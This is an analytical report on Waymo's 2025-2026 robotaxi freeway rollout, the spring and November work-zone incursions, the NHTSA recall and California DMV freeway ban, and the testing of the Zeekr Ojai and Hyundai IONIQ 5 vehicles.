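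Waymo also opened freeways to the public gradually. It first offered freeway trips to riders who had signed up for new features, although the service ran 24 hours a day. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that the app could match riders with a freeway route when it was "meaningfully faster". Waymo could therefore control how many freeway miles it drove by changing the number of eligible riders or how much time a freeway route had to save.

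It had good reason to limit them at first. Insurance Journal put the fleet at 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. If each of those 2,200 cars drove 20 freeway miles a day, the fleet would cover more than a million miles in 23 days, enough for even a rare fault to appear.

### Miami, Austin and the pace of later launches

In its *2025 year in review* (2025), published the following month, Waymo promised to open freeways in more cities during 2026. The next city to open was Miami, where Waymo had begun its first driverless trips for employees on 18 November 2025 (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch*). It opened the service to selected members of the public on 23 January 2026, over an area of 60 square miles. *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami* (Dahlberg, 2026) reported that those rides would not use highways for the time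 being.

That changed in April, when Waymo opened Miami to everyone and began introducing highway trips for riders who asked for early access. *Florida's New Way to Ride* (Waymo, 2026) supported the expansion with a claim that Waymo's system had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions. The announcement gave no separate figure for highways, so a strong record on city streets could account for most of that result.

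Waymo was slower to add freeways in Austin, even though its street service there was well established. By late April 2026, it had 300 cars in the city and had driven 10.7 million driverless miles there. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) that the company was still testing the freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but gave no date for public rides. Waymo evidently considered supervised driving on a city's own freeways necessary even after millions of driverless miles on that city's streets and public freeway service in other cities.

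Austin's public freeway rides probably began between late July and mid-November 2026. Waymo's list of cities for restarting freeway service in July included Miami and the first three areas but not Austin, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). By November, Potter counted Austin among the five areas with freeway service.

| Area | Driverless freeway trips for employees | First public freeway rides | Time between them |
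|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | January 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 22 months |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 12 August 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 15 months |
| Los Angeles | 28 January 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 9.5 months |
| Miami | No earlier than 18 November 2025 | April 2026 | At most about 5 months |
| Austin | Probably after 28 April 2026 | Probably late July to mid-November 2026 | Probably under 7 months |

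The intervals for the first three areas get shorter mainly because Waymo opened all three to the public on the same day. Los Angeles started last, so it had the shortest wait. The shorter wait does not prove Waymo needed less evidence there, and the longer Phoenix trial may have provided much of the evidence for the other two areas.

Miami is better evidence that Waymo learned to move faster. Waymo had no driverless cars there until November 2025, so its employees could not have taken driverless highway trips in the city before then. It opened highway rides to the public about five months after its first driverless trip of any kind in Miami. In Los Angeles, employee freeway trips alone lasted about twice as long. Experience from the first three areas is a likely reason, though Waymo did not say how much each city's testing relied on it.

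Waymo added freeways more slowly in other cities. When it opened the first freeways to the public in November 2025, it named Austin and Atlanta as future freeway cities, but Atlanta was not among the five areas with the service a year later. In Dallas, Waymo had not yet begun its driverless freeway tests when it opened its service on the city's streets to everyone in August 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

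## How freeway driving was withdrawn in 2026

Waymo's public freeway service ran for about six months before the company stopped it. In April and May 2026, driverless Waymo cars drove into lanes closed for road work, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo changed its software and resumed the rides in late July. In November, three more cars entered a closure, and California barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state.

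Most of the public information about spring 2026 comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. The report is Waymo's own account of its mistakes. It lists 13 work-zone incursions, in which driverless cars entered lanes closed for construction, and two decisions to restrict freeway driving. A third restriction followed in November.

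| Start of restriction | Events before it | Who imposed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or after 20 April | Six incursions in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April | Waymo | After operational fixes; the filing gives no date |
| 19 May | Seven incursions in the Bay Area on 18 May | Waymo | Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and public rides in late July |
| 11 November | Three incursions on US 101 on 5 November, and an encounter with police on I-280 on 6 November | California's DMV, then Waymo in its other markets | Still in force on 20 November |

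### Missed ramp signs in Phoenix

On Saturday 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such incursions followed on Sunday 19 April. The road agency had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them beforehand and routed its cars elsewhere, so that they didn't need to read the signs.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which can restrict cars already in service, began reviewing all six events on 20 April. The filing mentions no committee meeting in the nine days after the first event. One car missing a sign may have seemed like an isolated error, but that was much harder to believe after five incursions in one day.

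The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. The word "operational" suggests changes in how Waymo ran the fleet, such as routing cars away from closed ramps. The filing does not specify whether the restriction applied outside Phoenix, how long it lasted or whether specialists drove the affected freeways in the meantime. Waymo also began offering highway trips to some riders in Miami that month, while it was dealing with the missed closures in Phoenix.

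### Between the cones in the Bay Area

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones from open freeway lanes into adjacent lanes closed for construction. In Phoenix, the cars had taken ramps they should have avoided, but keeping cars off closed ramps would not have prevented the Bay Area incidents.

*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a 19 May post on X in which a passenger described a similar trip. By the passenger's account, the car went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from police while the passenger felt "utterly helpless". The recording of the trip is mostly audio and Waymo's filing does not mention the trip, so the details are uncertain. But passengers have very little control in this situation. If they press "Pull over", a system that hasn't recognised a construction zone might stop inside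 it.

The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. It acted on the seven incursions "and other events". The filing does not describe those other events, so the full count may be higher than 13. The pause was public by 22 May. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo would not take riders to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the holiday weekend. The pause also covered Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to the Miami Herald, and Waymo said it expected to resume the routes soon.

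The 13 incursions happened on only three days. Waymo's cars share the same driving software, so if one car enters a closure by mistake, the next to arrive may do the same. Human drivers usually don't follow someone who drives through a line of cones. Blocking that stretch of road for Waymo's whole fleet within minutes of the first incursion could therefore prevent several more.

### Why the cars entered

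Waymo said the system failed to recognise the construction zone in some cases and was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" in others. The filing attributes the Phoenix incursions to missed signs and the Bay Area ones to either cause or both, without breaking down the seven cars by cause.

Failing to recognise a zone is mainly a perception problem. Cones on a fast road stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. The system has to recognise that a row of cones forms a boundary and that the empty road behind it is closed, even if nothing blocks the way. At a ramp, it also has to connect the words on a sign with its planned route.

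The problem of priority can occur even when the system detects the cones, because it chooses a path by comparing the risks of each option. Suppose a truck ahead brakes hard or drifts towards the car. The coned-off lane may look like the safest escape because it is empty for the next hundred metres. A human driver might also cross the cones to avoid a crash, but would expect workers or a parked machine farther along. If the system gives too little weight to that danger, it will choose the closed lane too readily. The truck is a hypothetical example, as Waymo did not name the hazards that its cars were avoiding.

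Waymo needed to improve how its cars recognized closures and also correct the wrong priority, because fixing one problem would not fix the other.

### The recall and its remedy

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo said its other systems were not capable of it.

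The recall did not require cars to go back to a workshop, because Waymo owned every affected vehicle and could update the software itself. It had already removed the danger by keeping the cars off freeways while the update was pending. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's 17 June letter acknowledging the recall, describes this restriction as a change to the "scope of vehicle operations".

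Waymo called both the recall and the freeway restriction voluntary, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The recall was voluntary in the sense that NHTSA did not order it, but federal law requires a manufacturer to notify the agency and provide a remedy once it decides that its product has a safety defect.

The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June only outlined the remedy. Waymo filed a fuller description on 2 July, with six parts:

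- **Recognition.** The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- **Priority.** It gives construction zones more appropriate weight against other freeway hazards.
- **Speed.** The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.
- **Emergency vehicles.** The car responds better to them when it detects that it may be in such a zone.
- **Planned closures.** Operational changes help Waymo identify these zones and reduce the chance that a car enters one.
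- **Remote assistance.** Staff outside the car can do more to help after it has entered a zone.

The changes to recognition and priority directly address the stated causes. The operational changes help even if the software fails, but only for closures that Waymo knows about, so they can do little when a crew starts early or makes an unannounced emergency repair.

Slowing down shortens the braking distance if a car enters a construction zone anyway. Waymo did not publish the speed it chose or the confidence threshold for slowing. A low threshold also carries a risk, because a car that misidentifies an open lane as a construction zone and brakes could be hit from behind.

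Remote assistance also comes after the car has entered a coned-off zone. It may help the car leave without going deeper, but a specialist in the driver's seat could steer away before the car reached the cones.

Waymo says its improved response to emergency vehicles applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. It may not have covered what happened on I-280 in November, when an officer was slowing traffic on an otherwise normal freeway.

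### Two dates for the return

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. According to the amended filing, the company "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. But Engadget reported on 29 July that Waymo's cars were starting to use freeways again, and Barmann wrote a day later that they would return to Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

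Both dates are probably right. "Freeway operations" can include any driving on a freeway, with or without passengers, while the July reports were about the service open to the public. If so, Waymo's cars returned to freeways almost five weeks before ordinary riders did.

It is unclear who was in the cars when freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Waymo may have started with specialists at the wheel, with employees riding in driverless cars, or with a small number of public trips. During the November pause, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists while its driverless cars stayed off. If it did the same in May and June, supervised driving never stopped, and only driverless driving resumed on 25 June, perhaps with employees on board. But the filing does not show whether Waymo handled both pauses the same way.

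Riders in Phoenix and Miami also had to wait until late July, so California's permits do not explain the delay. Waymo evidently wanted more evidence, or more time to introduce the service gradually, before it resumed freeway trips for the public.

Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public much faster than it had first opened them. In Phoenix, it had taken 22 months to go from employee trips to public ones. In 2026, it went from the restriction of 19 May to public rides in about ten weeks. The shorter timeline was arguably reasonable, since the system could still merge and brake, and engineers could concentrate on the behaviour they had changed. But a short return depends heavily on having identified the fault correctly.

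### November

On 5 November, 14 weeks after Engadget reported the return, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes that description from the DMV. All of Waymo's driverless cars had received the recall software by the end of June, so these three were presumably running it or a later version. In its public statement, Waymo did not explain why they entered. The cars may have failed to detect the closure or prioritized the wrong thing, or Waymo may have lacked information about the planned work. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

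The next day, a Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them, usually so that someone can clear a hazard ahead. Video showed the Waymo trying to get past the California Highway Patrol vehicles. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter.

During both traffic breaks and work zones, the road ahead of the car may be physically clear even though people have closed it to traffic. A system that is very good at avoiding objects can still fail in these situations, because the danger comes from driving into the empty space. During a traffic break there may not even be a cone or a sign, so the system has to interpret the officer's driving.

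The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, one day short of a year after the company began offering freeway rides to the public. The order became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The failure of an earlier fix was also part of the DMV's case. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman said that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to incidents on 18 May.

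Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was reasonable, because the software that failed near Burlingame was also driving cars in those cities. In May the company had restricted its cars the day after the incursions, whereas in November the first announced restriction came from the state, six days after the cars entered the closure.

The order did not affect driving on city streets, so the DMV could act on the hazard it had identified without stopping Waymo's service, which by the company's figures was providing more than half a million trips a week across the country.

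### Which tests the order bars

Press reports disagreed about whether Waymo could still test on California's freeways. KQED wrote that the DMV had restricted the company from "operating or testing its autonomous vehicles" there. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, also reported a bar on testing, with no exception for cars with a driver. Read literally, the restriction described in either report would have ended supervised tests too.

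The DMV's own wording is narrower. In the statement quoted by Associated Press, the order bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", where "driverless" applies to both operating and testing. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the DMV had placed the restriction on Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The DMV's rules put tests with a person at the wheel under a separate drivered testing permit, which was not one of the two restricted.

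So Waymo may still test its system on the state's freeways as long as a specialist is in the driver's seat. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the company would continue highway tests with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car.

The distinction also makes sense as a safety measure. The hazard the DMV found was cars entering construction zones with nobody able to stop them. Waymo needs freeway driving to show that it has solved the problem, and an attentive specialist can usually brake or steer away in time. But a tired or distracted one could still let a car through, so the order reduces the danger to road crews without removing it.

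### Waymo's defence

Waymo replied that the "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Its reply covered the construction closure but not the encounter with police on I-280. The 13 incursions in the spring also caused no injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. Only sixteen incursions are known, and whether anyone was hurt depended partly on where the crew was standing, which Waymo does not control. The cars may have been far from any worker in some cases and nearly hit someone in others. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know each car's speed, how far it travelled inside the zone and how close it came to people or machines.

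Waymo has also cited its overall record in disputes of this kind. Potter reported its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, across all its driverless miles. These figures are a serious argument against taking Waymo's cars off the road altogether. They are much weaker evidence about freeways, where the public had ridden for only about nine of the previous twelve months and in only some cities. An incursion that ends without a collision isn't counted as a crash, so Waymo could have an excellent crash record and still be exposing road workers to a danger that most human drivers avoid.

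The DMV had grounds for calling the episodes "recurring". The known incursions include five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three in a single closure near Burlingame. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and they were uncommon relative to the millions of miles driven each week, but "isolated" is a poor description of failures that several cars repeat on the same day.

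### What the earlier stages had left unsettled

Waymo has not fully explained why its years of supervised freeway driving, and the employee trips that followed, did not expose the problem. There are at least three plausible explanations.

Specialists may have hidden the system's problem with road works during supervised driving. A careful specialist who sees cones ahead is likely to take over before anyone can see how the system would respond. Waymo can simulate the rest of the drive, but the result depends on how well the simulation represents the cones, the other traffic and the system's reactions. Many uneventful supervised trips past road works could therefore have given engineers too much confidence.

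Another possibility is that the test cars rarely encountered the combination of circumstances that led to the failures. The Bay Area incursions may have required a gap in the cones and another hazard at the same moment, which cars in a small employee service might not encounter for a long time. This explanation is less convincing for Phoenix, where the cars missed signs for planned ramp closures. Such closures are routine on city freeways, and Waymo had carried employees on driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for longer than anywhere else.

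Waymo releases new software regularly, and an update may also have changed how the system weighed a closed lane against other hazards. If so, even perfect results in 2024 would have been weak evidence of how the cars would drive in 2026. More supervised miles before the launch would not have helped, but thorough construction-zone tests of every later release might have.

The third explanation deserves more attention, because people discussing readiness tend to assume that a system either has or has not mastered a type of road. But the explanation must be incomplete if the November cars failed in the same way as the earlier ones. By then Waymo had investigated the fault, rewritten the relevant software and added operational checks, and three cars still drove into a closure.

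In Waymo's favour, its stated safety criteria include monitoring cars in use, and no company can find every fault before opening a service. In May that monitoring led to a restriction within a day and a recall within three weeks, which is how the process should work once a fault has appeared. But monitoring gives road crews less protection, because it detects an incursion only after a car has driven in among them.

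### Conditions for a return

The California restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. According to MyNewsLA, the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requirement covers much more than the closure on US 101, and more than the June remedy, which improved the response to emergency vehicles only around construction zones.

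The DMV has not announced a mileage target or a pass mark for these conditions. It will review what Waymo submits and can keep the restriction if it finds that deficiencies remain. Potter reported that the DMV had given no timetable.

Tests with specialists can provide some of this evidence by showing how early the system recognises real closures, in different cities and at night, and whether it begins to change lanes in time. They are less useful for showing what happens after a mistake, because a specialist should not let a car carry on towards a road crew to see whether it corrects itself. Waymo can test that on a closed course, with dummies in place of workers, or in simulation. A convincing case would probably need all three kinds of test and an explanation of why the June remedy was not enough.

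Outside California, Waymo can decide when to resume, so it could in principle bring freeway rides back in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while the California order remains in force. But it would then have to justify freeway driving in those cities with a system that California still considered a hazard. The pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a return since.

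## New vehicles: the Zeekr-built Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5

The cars that drove into construction zones in the spring of 2026 used Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which it installs on the Jaguar I-PACE. Meanwhile, Waymo was putting its newer, sixth-generation system on two other vehicles. It began taking the specialists out of the Zeekr-built Ojai in February, and by 19 August anyone in San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles could ride in one. The Hyundai IONIQ 5 was driving itself with a specialist on board by July, but Waymo does not appear to have announced any driverless trips in it by early December.

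A new car presents a different problem from a new type of road. When the Jaguar first drove on freeways, Waymo was using a familiar car in unfamiliar traffic. The Ojai first drove in San Francisco on streets Waymo knew well, but with new sensors and different brakes and steering.

### What carries over to another car

Much of what Waymo has learned applies to any car, including traffic law, maps, the habits of other drivers and much of the software that predicts what a cyclist will do next. In its February announcement of the new hardware, Waymo wrote that it was building "a Driver and not a vehicle", and that it rearranges the sensors and generalises its AI to suit each base car. Perception and vehicle control need the most new work.

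A car's shape affects what its sensors can detect. For example, if a sensor is 2 metres above the ground and 0.8 metres in from the edge of a roof 1.7 metres high, the roof blocks its view of the ground for about 4.5 metres beyond the side of the car. Raising the sensor by 10 centimetres shrinks this blind strip to 3.4 metres. Waymo covers the area close to the car with short-range lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, but engineers have to work out the blind spots again for each vehicle body.

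The system also needs an exact measurement of where each sensor points. If a camera is half a degree off, the system will place an object 100 metres ahead almost 90 centimetres to one side, or about a quarter of a lane. Another car's roof may flex or heat up differently, so a mounting that holds its position on the Jaguar might drift on that car.

Engineers also need new measurements of how long the brakes and steering take to respond to the computer's commands, and of how hard the car slows with one passenger or four. A longer car swings differently through a tight turn, so a path that suits the Jaguar could take another vehicle's rear wheel over a kerb.

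The backup systems are harder to carry over to a new vehicle. If power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can push the brake pedal or turn the wheel with more force. A driverless car needs a second way to brake and steer, and enough reserve power to use it. These systems depend heavily on the base car, so a successful test of the Jaguar's backup brakes is little evidence that the Ojai's will work. Until engineers have tested the Ojai's backup systems, a specialist can brake and steer if the main systems fail.

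The design of the doors and entry matters more when there is no driver to help passengers. The Ojai has powered sliding doors, a low step and a flat floor. Its sliding doors cannot swing into a passing cyclist, but the car must still check that nobody is caught in them before it drives away. The IONIQ 5 has hinged doors like the Jaguar's, so pick-ups and drop-offs should change less.

Perception software may be the hardest part to transfer. Engineers train it on huge numbers of images and laser scans, so it learns the peculiarities of the sensors that recorded them. A camera with a different lens, resolution or position produces different images of the same pedestrian. Software trained on the old images may still recognise most pedestrians but do worse with those who are far away or half hidden.

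That also weakens the evidence Waymo gets from replaying past drives. By February 2026 the company had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, but most of its recordings came from older sensors. Engineers can convert or simulate some of the data, but they cannot recover detail that an older camera never captured. They need recordings from the new sensors, and cars with specialists aboard are an obvious way to collect them.

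### Fewer cameras on the Ojai

The Ojai differs from the Jaguar in both the car and the sensors. It has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 42% fewer sensors than the Jaguar, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. That implies about 40 sensors on the Jaguar, 29 of them cameras, so nearly all of the reduction is in cameras.

InsideEVs' *Waymo's Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* lists 16 cameras. The lower figure is probably right, because Waymo says the new system has less than half as many cameras as the old one, which had 29.

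Waymo could remove so many cameras because each new one records 17-megapixel images. The Next Web reported that the cameras' views overlap all the way around the car and that the system can identify objects up to 500 metres away in the dark. Waymo also redesigned the lidar to cope better with heavy road spray and reflective signs, and added self-cleaning mechanisms to the cameras.

With fewer cameras, each one tends to cover a larger share of the view, so a muddy lens could block more of it. Waymo relies on lidar and radar to cover what the camera misses. That is a sensible design, but the Jaguar's record isn't evidence of how well it works, because the Jaguar has 29 cameras. Waymo has to block or disable the new sensors and check whether the system detects the problem and responds safely.

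Waymo still has a strong financial reason to switch vehicles. Morgan Stanley estimated that an Ojai costs roughly $125,000 and a Jaguar I-PACE $200,000, The Next Web reported. At those prices, 1,000 Ojais would cost $75 million less than 1,000 I-PACEs. The saving gives Waymo an incentive to keep testing short, though a serious crash in a new van could cost it much more.

### How the Ojai lost its specialist

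Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Zeekr builds the base vehicle in Ningbo, China, and ships it to Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo installs the sensors and computers, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* explains.

InsideEVs reported in February 2026 that Waymo had until then tested the van on public roads with safety drivers in the front seat. The supervised period therefore ended around that time, but it is unclear when the van first drove itself there, and nobody outside Waymo can say how many months or miles the supervised testing took.

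California had already approved driverless deployment of the Ojai in November 2025, so specialists evidently stayed in the vans for about three months after they were no longer required. In its February announcement, Waymo said it would "continue" giving trips to employees and their guests as it moved to driverless operation, so employees had probably already been riding with specialists on board. Driverless trips were to start in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

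| Stage of the Ojai | Start | Vans | Purpose Waymo gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist at the wheel | Not published | Not published | None found for this stage |
| Driverless trips for employees and guests | Announced February 2026 | Not published | Refining the rider experience |
| Driverless trips for selected riders | Announced 28 May 2026 | About 100 | Feedback on a "novel experience" |
| Driverless trips for all riders in three cities | 19 August 2026 | About 300 | General service |

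The Miami Herald's *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* gives the figure of about 100 vans, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* gives the figure of 300. Waymo had 3,871 fifth-generation systems when it issued its recall in June, so the first hundred vans were about 2.5% of the fleet, and a fault that appeared only in the Ojai would have affected few trips.

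Both purposes Waymo gave for the driverless stages concern comfort and convenience. That makes sense if Waymo had already made its readiness determination, though it presumably kept checking how the vans drove. Nothing in its public statements suggests that employees were there to test basic functions such as braking.

The vans began picking up selected riders in June, a few weeks after the announcement, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026), published on 10 July. Waymo had said the rides would be free while it collected feedback, but in California it could not yet charge for them because a state agency had not finished its review.

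CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reported the approval on 14 August, and Waymo opened the Ojai to everyone five days later. The timing suggests that waiting for approval affected the length of this stage. Waymo did not need California's permission to open the van to everyone in Phoenix, but riders there had to wait until the same day, so it may have wanted a single launch. Either way, the 12 weeks between the two announcements are a poor measure of how much testing the van needed.

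The selected riders' trips also couldn't have shown much about rare crashes. In June, Waymo's fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 miles per car. At that rate, 100 Ojais would have covered 1.2 million miles in those 12 weeks, and 300 would have covered 3.6 million. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Atlanta would have about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, or one every 4.5 million. Ojais no safer than human drivers could therefore easily have completed the stage without such a crash.

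Waymo must therefore have relied on other evidence to judge the risk of serious crashes, such as simulation, closed-course tests and the Jaguar's record. The Jaguar's record is reasonable evidence about behaviour that carries over to the new van, but it is weakest as evidence about the van's sensors, brakes and backup systems, which are the parts that changed.

### The earlier move from the Pacifica to the I-PACE

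Waymo had changed the car and the sensors together once before. Its first driverless taxis, in the suburbs of Phoenix, were Chrysler Pacifica minivans with the fourth-generation system. In March 2020, the company introduced the fifth-generation system, which it was installing on the I-PACE.

Waymo opened its driverless Pacifica service to the public that October but kept specialists in the Jaguars for more than a year afterward, until employees began riding without them in San Francisco in 2022. Waymo evidently didn't treat the Pacifica's driverless record as proof that the Jaguar was ready.

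San Francisco's hills and crowded streets were also much harder to drive than the Phoenix suburbs, so the new vehicle alone cannot explain the Jaguar's long supervised period. The company had to learn the city, the car and the sensors at the same time. It started driving the Ojai in cities where its Jaguars were already operating without specialists. If the Ojai needed less supervision than the Jaguar, familiar streets may explain much of the difference.

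During the earlier change, Waymo also let the public ride in San Francisco with specialists at the wheel. It announced no such stage for the Ojai, whose first public riders travelled without a specialist. Waymo could gather opinions about the Ojai's seats and doors with or without a specialist in the car, so the difference probably reflects greater confidence in the system.

### The IONIQ 5 still has a specialist

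The IONIQ 5 is a useful comparison because the main change is the car itself. Waymo had been running the sixth-generation system without specialists in the Ojai for months before it announced on 8 July that a "growing fleet" of IONIQ 5s had begun driving with specialists. Waymo said this phase was meant to validate the technology for driverless operation, a more direct statement about readiness than it made about the Ojai's later stages.

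The Hyundai has a lower body than the van, so its sensors may be in different places, and its brakes, steering and backup systems are different. But engineers already had recordings from the new cameras, lidars and radars, and software trained to interpret them. They could concentrate on fitting a known system to another car, which should take less supervised driving.

The start date is less certain than Waymo's announcement suggests. InsideEVs reported in February that Waymo was testing Hyundai robotaxis on public roads with safety drivers. Those may have been a few early prototypes, or cars that people drove by hand to collect data. If they were already driving themselves, the supervised period began at least five months before Waymo announced it.

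By early December, Waymo had not announced any stage beyond specialist testing for the car. Hyundai may not have supplied many production cars by then. Sina Auto's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026) relayed a report that Hyundai had told investors in August to expect the first deliveries to Waymo in the last quarter of the year. Since Waymo already had a test fleet in July, those deliveries were presumably the first cars meant for regular service.

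Hyundai plans to build tens of thousands of IONIQ 5 robotaxis for Waymo in Georgia, according to *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026). A fault in the Hyundai version could therefore eventually affect many more cars than a fault in the first hundred Ojais.

Driverless IONIQ 5s already carry paying passengers in Las Vegas, but they belong to Motional, Hyundai's self-driving company. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, reported that the service opened on 2 December after a pilot that began in 2022. Motional uses a different driving system from Waymo's, so its service may show that the base car is suitable for driverless use, but it cannot show that Waymo's system is ready to drive it.

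### Has the Hyundai needed less supervision?

There is no good evidence so far that the IONIQ 5's supervised period has been shorter than the Ojai's, because the start of one and the end of the other are unknown. By early December, the Hyundai had been driving with specialists for almost five months counting from Waymo's announcement in July, or at least ten months counting from the tests that InsideEVs reported.

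Even exact dates would only roughly indicate how much supervised testing each vehicle had, because the number of test cars matters as much as the number of months. At 1,000 miles a week each, 20 cars would take about five months to drive 430,000 miles, and 200 cars would take about two weeks. To compare the two vehicles fairly, an outsider would need to know the supervised miles for each, how often specialists took over and where the cars drove.

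A shorter period for the Hyundai would fit the idea that a known sensor system makes a new car easier to approve. But it could also reflect better simulation, a larger team, pressure to put new cars into service, or a decision by Waymo to accept less evidence. The dates alone would not show which of these explanations apply.

A longer period with a specialist in the car would be just as hard to interpret. Waymo could keep the specialist there for months after its engineers were satisfied with the car's driving, because production cars were still arriving or its California permit did not yet cover the IONIQ 5.

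Waymo did not automatically extend the Ojai's approval to the Hyundai. By July, the sixth-generation system was carrying the public without specialists in three cities, yet the company put specialists in the Hyundai, the next car to use it. Waymo evidently considers a change of base vehicle large enough to require some supervised driving, even when the sensors and software are largely the same.

### A new car on a freeway

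By the summer of 2026, the Jaguar had carried the public on freeways, and the Ojai had carried them on city streets. Concluding from these records that an Ojai could drive on freeways requires assuming that switching from the Jaguar to the Ojai has the same effect on both kinds of road, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Slightly weaker brakes that hardly matter in the city could cause a crash on a freeway. If the Jaguar can slow at 7 m/s² and the new car at 6.5 m/s², the new car needs about 1.3 metres more to stop from 35 mph and 4.6 metres more from 65 mph. These numbers are illustrative, and the Ojai's brakes may well be better than the Jaguar's.

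Other differences grow with speed. A crosswind pushes harder on a tall, boxy van than on a lower car, and the same small steering error takes a fast car out of its lane sooner. Waymo uses microphones to detect sirens and places them around the sensor dome on the roof partly to limit wind noise, which is worst at high speed. A van might therefore detect a siren later at 65 mph than at 25 mph.

Waymo's own documents show that it did not consider the Ojai ready to drive on freeways without a specialist. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company described products other than the recalled fifth-generation systems as "not capable of driverless freeway operation". The report does not name the Ojai, but Waymo's answers to riders' questions identify it as a sixth-generation vehicle, so the description applies to it.

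"Not capable" may mean only that Waymo had not enabled freeway driving on the Ojai, since the company sorted its vehicles by their driverless capabilities and the software on them. The van was not necessarily too slow, nor its sensors too weak. The new lidar can see through freeway spray, which suggests that Waymo designed the hardware with freeway driving in mind.

California's permit already covered driverless freeway trips in the Ojai, according to Waymo's January filing. The permit therefore does not prove that Waymo had tested every combination it allowed.

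| Waymo vehicle | City streets | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE | Driverless and open to the public | Driverless public rides from November 2025, paused since November 2026 |
| Zeekr Ojai | Driverless and open to the public in three cities since August 2026 | No driverless capability in June 2026, and no later launch announced |
| Hyundai IONIQ 5 | Specialist at the wheel | No driverless operation announced |

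The Ojai has probably never carried passengers on a freeway without a specialist. Taken at face value, the recall report rules out such trips up to June 2026, but it does not rule out supervised freeway tests, perhaps with employees on board.

Waymo could have enabled freeway driving on some Ojais between the recall and the November pause, but no announcement or report of such a trip seems to exist. The company had publicised each earlier step with the Jaguar, including employee trips, so its silence about the Ojai is fairly good evidence that the van stayed off freeways.

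A rider could not easily have told from Waymo's instructions whether the type of car affected freeway access. Google's *Freeway routes*, a help page for Waymo riders from before the Austin freeway service began, says that access depends on the city and on whether Waymo has given that rider permission. It does not mention the type of car, so two people with the same freeway access might have been offered different routes because one got a Jaguar and the other an Ojai.

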